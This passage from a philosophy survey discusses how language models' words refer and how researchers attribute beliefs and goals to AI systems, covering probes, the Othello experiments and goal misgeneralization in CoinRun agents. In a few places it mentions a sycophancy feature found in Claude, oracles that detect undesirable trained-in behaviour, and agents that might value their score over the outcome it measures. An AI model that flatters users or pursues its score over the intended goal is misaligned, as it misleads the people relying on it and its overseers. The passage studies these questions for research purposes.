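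Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article that consisted of this one mistaken sentence. He cannot tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His name "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it leads back to Peano. The difference is that the ants did not get the name from anyone.

A language model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. Its input was more than bare symbols, because it included a name people had long used for Peano. Luke has no access to the history of that name and is even wrong about whom it traces back to, yet that history determines whom he is talking about. So a model's lack of access to the history is no reason to deny that its words refer.

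Mandelkern and Linzen claim only to have defeated this one argument. They think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, and they leave it open. Membership might require a speaker to draw some of the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree. That should be easy for a model, since it learns relations between words. Membership might also require an intention to use words as the community does. Small children would fail this requirement if the intention had to be explicit, so it is more reasonable to require an implicit one. Luke has such an intention and the ants do not, but it is hard to say whether a model does.

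They end with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. In time he writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy refers to Peano, which is good evidence that reference does not need perception. But Izzy has a human brain, and we naturally assume that he wants to get out and means what he writes, so the case doesn't show whether reference needs intentions.

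Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, replying as internalists, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as names, but warn against drawing conclusions from it about reference in general. Noam Chomsky's example of "London" illustrates the internalist worry. London can be polluted, vote for a mayor and move further up the Thames, and no single object seems to do all three. A chain that leads back to one object does not explain how people shift between these uses, which internalists explain by concepts in the speaker's head. This limits what the argument can establish, but it does not affect Mandelkern and Linzen's claim about "Peano".

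### Can training replace an intention?

Kripke held that a speaker must intend to preserve a name's reference, which language models cannot do if they have no intentions. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that they have none, but argues that the names they produce still refer, and to the same things as when we use them.

Koch argues that a speaker needs the intention only when she first picks up a name. People usually use names automatically, without thinking about following others, so for later uses it is enough that the speaker has not decided to use the name differently. A model trivially meets this condition. When a speaker first picks up a name, however, something has to ensure that her later uses continue the earlier ones. In people an intention ensures this, and Koch argues that in a model the training does.

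A typical model goes through three stages of training. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It then learns to follow instructions, since otherwise it might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Finally, people's feedback makes its answers more helpful and less harmful. Koch thinks the first stage passes on reference, because it makes the model use words as they occur in the training text. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, and Koch thinks the way models are built excludes them too. He admits that somebody could train a system to depart from human usage, but developers don't train language models this way.

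This seems right for "Peano", because nearly everyone who writes the name means the same man. It is less clear for common names. A model that invents a book and attributes it to "George Smith" is in much the same position as Kripke's teacher, who made up a story about a mathematician of that name. The model got the name from training text about many George Smiths, and training does not settle which of them its sentence is about. It is probably about none of them. So even if training connects a model with the history of a name, the rest of the text must help to determine which history matters. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

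Koch reaches the same conclusion from the theories of Evans and Devitt. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that for a model, this information is statistical data about which words occur near the name. People wrote the text that produced the data, so the name refers to the dominant source of their information. A model's "Madagascar" then refers to the island, as it should. The result is more doubtful for a model trained only on the mistaken article, because the information that someone proved arithmetic incomplete arguably comes from Gödel.

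Koch extends his argument to other words that people introduce through examples, including "water" and "tiger" but also words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". How people introduced a word makes little difference here, because a model usually picks up words that already refer.

Jumbly Grindrod makes a similar case using theories of linguistic rather than mental content. In his later work, Evans distinguished people who know the bearer of a name from people who only pick the name up from them, and a model could be like the second group. On Millikan's theory, words get their functions much as hearts do, because people kept reproducing words whose earlier uses were useful. The words a model produces descend from those earlier uses. Grindrod concludes that a model's words can have meaning even if nothing in the model meets the conditions for thought, because an existing language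 supplies the meaning.

### Water, XYZ and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that getting from a word's history to its reference is harder than Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. He criticizes what he calls naive externalism, the view that the history of a name or kind word is enough to ground its reference, without any beliefs or intentions. He notes that Mandelkern and Linzen find this view promising but don't quite endorse it.

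Ostertag points out that Kripke's chain depends on speakers' intentions as well as causal links. Without those intentions, Kripke's account gives no reason to think that a name at the end of the chain refers to anyone. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not depend on deferring to others, as Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued. He doubts that either condition holds.

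His other argument would apply even if nobody needed intentions. It relies on the idea that "Why did this happen?" always means "Why did this happen and not that?" Suppose John has paresis but José and Maryan do not. Paresis is a late effect of syphilis that develops in only one in ten people with the untreated disease, and in nobody else. If John had untreated syphilis and the others did not, this explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though most people like him never get it. Following Peter Lipton, Ostertag holds that a good answer must mention a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not happen.

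Mandelkern and Linzen explain the reference of "water" by its history. That history explains well why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in it. It is less clear why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever H2O was and so played a part in the history too. The table lists the differences between H2O and oxygen that Ostertag considers on behalf of the naive externalist.

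| Proposed difference | Problem |
|---|---|
| Our use of "water" leads back to H2O | It leads back to oxygen as well |
| H2O was there when people introduced the word | So was oxygen |
| We defer to chemists, who use "water" when H2O is present | Oxygen is then present too |
| Chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H2O | They also ask for a glass of drinking water |
| They use it only for pure samples when they talk about science | What they count as water depends on the experiment |

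Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of chemistry, raises the last problem. A chemist who wants warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept ordinary water, but she may need a particular mixture of isotopes for a sensitive measurement. A naive externalist would also have to explain, without appealing to the speakers' beliefs, how ordinary speakers defer to chemists' scientific uses of "water" and not to their requests for a drink.

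One could object that a question need not imply a contrast, so Mandelkern and Linzen need only explain why "water" refers to H2O, not why it refers to H2O rather than something else. Ostertag replies that the word's leading back to H2O doesn't explain why it refers to H2O once we know that it also leads back to oxygen.

His argument is a version of the qua problem, which applies equally to people. A speaker who says "This liquid is called water" can use her concept of a liquid to exclude oxygen, so something besides history helps fix the word's reference. But a child who learns the word later need not exclude oxygen herself, and perhaps a model need not either. The argument about oxygen therefore refutes the view that history alone fixes reference, but not the view that training can pass on a reference that people have already fixed. The argument about intentions is more serious because it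 concerns the step at which a word's reference would pass to a model.

### Words that refer without a speaker

The names on a photocopy refer to people even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from cases like this. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop her idea into bibliotechnism, their name for the view that models are such tools and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

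If bibliotechnism is true, a model's words can have only derived reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has original reference because an agent produced it. The same word in a printed copy of her book has derived reference, since it refers to Shakespeare only because hers did. Even if someone photocopied the page by accident, the name on the photocopy would refer to him. The best answer to Ostertag's point about intentions is probably that Kripke's condition applies to speakers who take up a name, and a copy of a name can refer without meeting it.

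Language models, however, mostly write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald compare some simpler programs:

- One program copies single words from its training text at random. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to Shakespeare, but most of its output is gibberish. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together by accident.
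- Another takes a sentence that somebody wrote and replaces the names in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The program reliably preserves the structure of the original, so the new sentence inherits that structure as well as its words.

Grammatical structure alone does not give a model's words meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model must be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Today's models seem to meet this condition, because they nearly always produce intelligible text and would have produced gibberish if trained on it. A false statement about Shakespeare's birthday is still intelligible, so a model's factual mistakes do not show that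 its words lack meaning.

The proposal depends on a judgement about accidents that not everyone will share, and intelligibility is a rather coarse property. "He sat by the bank" is intelligible whether "bank" means a building or the side of a river, so something more specific must determine which it means. Lederman and Mahowald mention alternatives, such as whether a text is coherent, and think that none is quite adequate, but they add that the choice of property makes no essential difference. The general idea is plausible, because a model's sentences get both their words and the way those words fit together from sentences that people wrote.

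### SmartCredit

AI systems also produce outputs that are not sentences. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and the roughly 150,000 connections between them, but she can't tell from these what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same network might have learned to guess people's politics.

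Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is looking in the wrong place. A banknote's value depends on how people use it, so nobody could find out why it is valuable by examining its threads. In their view, the content of an AI system's output similarly depends on its history and surroundings. In SmartCredit's case, programmers trained the network on millions of old applications until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given.

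Existing externalist theories do not quite fit such a system, however, because philosophers designed them for people. On one theory, Jones's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors survived by recognising snakes, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. Kripke's theory requires a speaker's intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern of such theories and remove the conditions that only happen to be true of humans. They apply Kripke's theory to SmartCredit's use of "high risk", Evans's to how it refers to Lucie, and a theory based on functions to how it connects the two. Mandelkern and Linzen, by contrast, think externalism may apply to language models without such changes.

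It is hard to know how much to remove from a theory, because one that required only some relation or other to the environment would explain almost nothing. To choose between possible theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt Williamson's idea that the best interpretation maximises the thinker's knowledge. In their version, it maximises the interpreter's knowledge, because people attribute content to AI systems to learn something from them.

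This principle may give the wrong result for SmartCredit. The programmers trained it to match the assessors' scores, not to predict who repays a loan. Suppose the assessors were unfair to people who often move house. The bank would then learn more truths if "550" meant "an assessor would have given this applicant 550" than if it meant that the applicant is a poor risk. Yet the bank uses the score to measure risk, and Lucie would be right to complain that her score is false. Cappelen and Dever could answer that knowledge about risk matters more to the bank, but then the principle has to depend on what interpreters want to know as well as how much they would learn.

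### New names for new things

Derived reference can explain how a name refers only if people have already used that name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, to pick a historical person and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that the name refers to Robespierre. If so, the name did not inherit its reference from earlier use, because nobody had called him that.

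They call this the novel reference problem. It is harder still if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts did not exist before. Lederman and Mahowald do not report a test of this, but they think models could do it because other researchers have found that models can label and change the parts of pictures they produce with code.

If bibliotechnism is true and the new names refer, some person's attitudes must explain why. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the last stage of training, in which people give feedback, is critical for the meaning of a model's text. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models trained without this stage also produce text that seems meaningful, and conjecture that such models could invent names for things nearly as well.

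The intentions of a model's creators might also fix what its words refer to. A precise thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. Wheeler likewise derives the reference of a model's words from its designers' intentions. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the chatbot's new names refer. Someone who likes the thermometer comparison could accept this result, since a column of mercury can be a thermometer or a pressure gauge depending on what its makers built it for. Grindrod's approach avoids the question for familiar words, which have the same history whatever the designers wanted, but a new name has no earlier uses to give it a function.

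Perhaps the user who asks for the story intends the new name to refer to whoever the story describes. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a case in which nobody asks for the story. A program feeds random strings of words to a model, and one string happens to be the request for a story about a renamed historical figure. They think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. This judgement is less secure than the others, because on their own account a request produced in this way means nothing as a whole. A bibliotechnist could therefore reasonably say that the name in the answer doesn't refer to anyone.

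They think the most promising way for a bibliotechnist to explain reference is to appeal to the reader. On Cappelen and Dever's principle, a new name might refer because readers can learn something by taking it to refer. A sentence that the wind happens to write in the sand would not refer, since nobody could learn anything reliable from it. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be a word. Cappelen and Dever would have to explain why a model's output is more like language than the croak is. They could reply that the model's words descend from human words, but the name "Marion Starlight" does not.

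The problem would not arise if models had intentions. People introduce names by intending to refer to something with them, and a model could do the same. Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that the predictions are accurate, cover many kinds of situation and are easy to derive. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably go on to say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. You can predict this easily if you attribute to the model the belief that Lu is such a professor, but not if you start from its billions of numerical settings. If such explanations work well enough overall, an interpretationist can say that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, without claiming that GPT-4 is conscious.

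Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have attitudes of this undemanding sort. They also have some sympathy for a simpler response, which accepts that most of a model's words have derived reference but denies that its invented names refer at all. The drawback of this response is that it implies that text that seems meaningful is not fully meaningful.

The example leaves room for doubt because Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If only the description matters, it has to fit one of them clearly better than the other, and the description in a more careless story might not. Even then, an intention could settle whom the name stands for. But asking the model afterwards whom it meant would not be a reliable test, because it could give whichever answer best fitted the text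 it had already written.

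## Attributing beliefs and goals to the internal states of AI systems

Researchers who want to know whom a language model meant by "Marion Starlight" can look inside the model as well as at its answers. They can read and change every number in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Chalmers argues that interpreting an AI system is therefore a more practical task than Lewis's problem about Karl. He proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", which means building a second system that takes a full description of an AI system, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the first system's propositional attitudes as they change.

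A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. The log could not be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy is to log only the attitudes that are active. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes anew for each input. Beliefs that the network has but is not using would be in its weights, the numbers set during training.

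A list of an AI system's active concepts would not be enough to identify its beliefs and goals. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even a full proposition, such as that a war will break out, could be something the system expects or something it aims at. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers is willing to log "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. But anyone making such a log still has to get the contents of the attitudes right, and so needs some account of what fixes those contents.

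### Information and use

Chalmers observes that most theories of content appeal to information, to use or to both. The information a state carries depends on its causes, and its use depends on its effects. For example, if strengthening a pattern of activity makes a network talk about cats, that effect is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Causal and teleological theorists tend to emphasise information, while interpretationists tend to emphasise use. Information seems to explain the content of perception well, but it is less good at explaining concepts such as addition or democracy. Use explains those concepts better, but often leaves several interpretations open.

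Researchers can test whether a network's activations carry information about some fact by training a probe, a small separate program that receives only the activations and learns to predict the fact from them. If the probe can predict whether a picture contains a cat, including for pictures that were not in its training set, the activations carry information about cats. To test whether the network uses this information, researchers change the activations while the network is running. If the output changes as it should when the fact is different, the network was using the information.

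Probe results alone can be misleading about what a network represents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that extracts the history of a game from a network's activations and computes the position itself. The probe would then output a position that the network never represented.

Interventions can mislead too. Meng and colleagues found the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted that part until the model answered "Rome". The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change resembled a change of belief. But as Chalmers notes, it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome should be able to complete both sentences.

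Even a reliable correlation may not reveal a concept. Researchers analysing Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature, a pattern in the model's activations, that is active when the model flatters people, and labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may be more like a character trait than a thought. Another feature is active for texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it makes the model talk about the bridge obsessively. This is evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge and that the model uses that information, although other bridges can also activate the feature.

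### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment to combine the two methods used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only to predict the next move in lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board.

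After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had merely memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, about a quarter of the total. That copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

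The legal moves depend on the colour of the discs, so a network that tracked the board would have an advantage. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's eight layers.

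| Kind of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Even with random weights, the untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so if the nonlinear probe had been computing the board state itself, it should have done nearly as well on that network.

Li and colleagues intervened by altering the activations until the probe's output showed that a single square had changed, for example from white to black. They compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 cases, these predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered position, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned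 from any game what to do in an impossible position.

The experiment is strong evidence that the network has states carrying information about the board and that it uses this information. It does not show that the structure of those states determines which square each is about. If you turn an Othello board through 180 degrees, C5 changes places with F4, but the rules and the starting position stay the same. On structure alone, a state that tracks C5 could equally well be about F4. The natural reason to say it is about C5 is that the word "C5" in a list of moves affects it, and it in turn affects predictions about moves on and around that square.

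### Larger models and less favourable results

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same network. The facts a probe can find depend on how researchers describe them. A network might classify discs as black and white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is and to the opponent. These classifications match on black's turns and are reversed on white's, so a simple probe for one could fail even if a probe for the other would succeed.

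Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported that an unsupervised method, which needs no labelled examples, linked the models' states to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar features of the board. The original result was therefore probably not an accident of one network, though this accuracy is evidence only that the states carry information about the board, not that the models use it.

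Othello's rules are also rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that modelling the game shows an ability to model physical causes. They describe two 2025 studies of an ordinary language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features activate which others on the way from a question to an answer. Before writing a line of verse, the model activated candidate rhyming words for its end. To answer some factual questions, it combined facts stored separately. The same core features were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and features specific to one language handled only the final translation.

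The result about languages bears on whether a model's states are about words or about the world, which Chalmers calls a tricky question. If a state stood for the word "cheese", we would not expect it to respond to "fromage". A sceptic could reply that the shared feature stands for a pattern of usage common to both words. But cheese itself largely explains that pattern, so this description may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary one, that the feature stands for cheese.

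The activation oracle, a method from 2026, is closer to a thought log. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, so researchers don't need to train a separate probe for each proposition. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, such oracles can detect undesirable behaviour that later training has introduced into a model. But oracles may have the same weakness as a powerful probe, since an oracle trained on enough information could infer things that the other model doesn't represent.

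Some results are less encouraging. Vafa and colleagues tested models on board games, logic puzzles and routes through a city, and found that models that did well on existing tests could still have rather incoherent internal models. Other researchers have suggested that the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules about positions rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein think that in such cases the models may still have representations, but extremely complex and context-sensitive ones. This seems right about Othello, because a rule about positions still uses information about the board. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the network reasoning in an orderly way than against its internal states having content.

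### What a state must do to count as a belief

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned ideas about representation that many philosophers share into tests for neural networks. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

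Let Z be the property, for example whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and h the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The information that h carries about Z is then:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can measure H(Z | h) directly, but a probe's average error, if we also measure it in bits, cannot be lower than H(Z | h) except by chance. It follows that:

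I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average error of the probe

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information by removing it and seeing whether the system does worse. Suppose a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. Nobody knows how the rest of the network uses the activations, so she requires the intervention to make every plausible and successful probe less certain about the property. The intervention must also leave everything else unchanged, because damaging the model's information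 about sentence structure could also bring the two probabilities closer together.

Misrepresentation matters because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model's states can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not make the possibility of error a requirement for representation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Unlike Harding's account, it also does not define representation relative to a task. A test for finding representations can reasonably omit error, but a theory of content still needs it to avoid the disjunction problem about horses and cows.

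Belief is more demanding than representation in general. One can measure a person's credences by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a way of marking sentences as true or false. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, which is less convincing now that models carry out long tasks as agents. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

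- *Accuracy.* The states should mostly mark true sentences as true, on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence.* If the model marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the states should work for every subject.
- *Use.* The states should help to determine what the model writes.

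Accuracy is not enough. An earlier probe identified true sentences about common facts with over 80% accuracy, but its makers had not included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, the probe's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained it on some negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence is not enough either, because sentences that are true in some imaginary world can be as coherent as sentences that are true in ours.

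The accuracy standard is a form of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Lewis's version, which requires beliefs to suit the evidence, may be more appealing philosophically, but they consider it much harder to test. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, where the truth is usually what most people believe and what one can easily check online. A probe meant to detect truth may therefore detect popular opinion instead. The use standard may not separate the two, since popular opinion is at least as useful as the truth for predicting what people write. Sentences that most people get wrong would be a better test, if researchers can find enough of them.

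### Training, surroundings or deployment

Goldstein and Levinstein surveyed the main theories of mental representation and argued that language models meet a central condition from each. The models' internal states carry information and affect their behaviour, and the models reason in some familiar ways. Relations among the states also mirror relations in the world. For example, after seeing a few shades of red matched with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could predict the codes for shades of blue. Training retains weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection retains useful traits, so teleological theorists can assign functions to the states. Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that language models have robust representations but left open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

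Meeting one condition from each theory does not show that the theories would assign the same content. If a state is active when a model reads about cats, its immediate cause is text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused the text, so a long causal chain connects cats to the state. They add that representation may not need such a chain, since a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. Both replies allow the state to be about cats, but neither explains why it is about cats rather than text, which is the qua problem again.

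If content depends on the environment, then a log that records only a network's internal states will be incomplete. Chalmers describes three ways to deal with this:

- The interpreter can include facts about the environment. It may not be obvious in advance which facts matter, and some may be unknown.
- The interpreter can record only narrow content, which he thinks is enough for many purposes.
- The interpreter can use facts about the environment where they are available and descriptions elsewhere. For "water", the log would say "the clear liquid around here".

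The description works well for Oscar, but a model trained on text has no obvious location for "here" to refer to. A description like "the liquid that the writers of these texts call 'water'" might suit the model better. That description picks out H2O, but it also makes the model's thought partly about writers and words. Causal descriptivism has a similar consequence for people who borrow a name.

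*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the content of AI systems depends on what people use them for, not on how they were trained. On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting words. A component's function is what it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracks. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so forming plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, if a state helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about capital cities, carrying that information is its function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

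The proposal suits researchers who want to explain how well a system does its present job. It also implies that identical networks can differ in content if people use them differently, which is easier to accept for a tool than for a thinker. It is little help in interpreting states that contribute nothing to the system's intended job. If an agent pursues something that nobody deployed it to pursue, researchers will want to know what its goal is, but they cannot learn this from its deployment function.

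### Goals that training cannot tell apart

The methods for finding beliefs do not extend easily to goals. To train a probe for a proposition, researchers need examples where they know whether it is true, but they have no independent record of what a system wants. Chalmers mentions a classic use-based principle that a system desires p, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true.

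In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and an algorithm changes it so that actions that led to a reward become more likely. If the designers' intended outcome, the reward signal and some visible feature of the environment always occur together, training cannot favour an agent that wants one of them over an agent that wants another.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this can go wrong. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization,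 because the agents kept their skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal. Their formal definition requires that the agents' behaviour in the new levels be easier to predict from a goal than from a mechanical rule, as measured by the method Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle and the balloons.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

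An agent's score can be misleading evidence of what it wants. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Its training had rewarded it for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. Another agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training. When they became plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, as if it had come to want keys for their own sake.

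### What the theories imply about the coin

For an interpretationist, several combinations of beliefs and desires could explain why an agent runs past a coin. It may want to move right, or to reach the wall at the end. It may even want the coin but assume, reasonably enough given its training, that coins are always at the right end. These explanations predict different behaviour in further tests:

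| Explanation | Runs past a coin halfway along? | Turns back if the right end has no coin? | Stops at a similar wall halfway along? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and looks for it everywhere | no | yes | no |
| Wants the coin and assumes it is at the right end | yes | yes | no |
| Wants to reach the wall | yes | no | yes |
| Wants to move right | yes | no | no |

Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues gave more support to moving right than to reaching the wall as the agent's goal. *CoinRun* describes a situation in which the standard agent stayed stuck, while an agent that had kept learning in the new levels, without any reward, turned back for the coin. This counts against the idea that the standard agent wanted the coin and was merely mistaken about where it was, though one situation is not much evidence.

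Examining the agent's activations would help more. Researchers could train a probe to find the coin's position in the activations, then edit them so that the probe's reading changes. If the activations encode the position but editing it never affects where the agent goes, it is hard to maintain that the agent wants the coin.

Examining the agent's internal parts also makes it harder to say what its goal is. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. Training uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actor moving in a direction and the critic valuing a location. In the new levels only the actor determines what the agent does, so an interpretationist has reason to base the agent's goal on the actor.

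Causal theorists would ask what a particular state responds to. In training, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so a state that carried information about one also carried information about the other, and Dretske's appeal to the learning period cannot determine which one the state represents. A test based on Fodor's theory would show the network each without the other. If the wall still activates the state and the coin does not, then on this theory the state is not about the coin.

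Teleological theorists disagree about this case, as they did about the frog. Going right led to a reward only because it led to the coin, so on Millikan's approach the agent's goal may be the coin, which it now fails to reach. On Neander's approach, the goal depends on which movement the state has the function of producing, and this favours moving right. On the deployment account, the answer depends on what people want from the agent. If they use it to collect coins, its states fail to perform their function, but the same states would perform their function for someone who used the agent to explore levels to the end.

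Ku would probably attribute less. The agent receives only an image of the game, and these experiments give no evidence that it reasons about what causes the image. On her theory, it might therefore have preferences only about its own sensory states. One could test this by painting a false wall onto the image, letting the agent learn that such walls are an illusion, and seeing whether it discounts them.

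Suppose that another training run rewarded reaching the end of the level instead of getting the coin, but produced a network with exactly the same weights. The two agents would behave identically in every test, and an interpretationist who goes by their present organisation would attribute the same goal to both. On Millikan's approach, the first agent's goal is to get the coin and the second's is to reach the end of the level. No experiment on the agents could settle this disagreement, because it is about whether a goal should explain what an agent will do next or how the agent came to be the way it is.

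None of these tests distinguishes wanting the coin from wanting the reward signal. The CoinRun agent never observes its reward, so there is little reason to think it wants the signal. An agent that knows how its work is scored could want a high score more than the outcome the score is supposed to measure. Investigators could test for this by letting it obtain one without the other.
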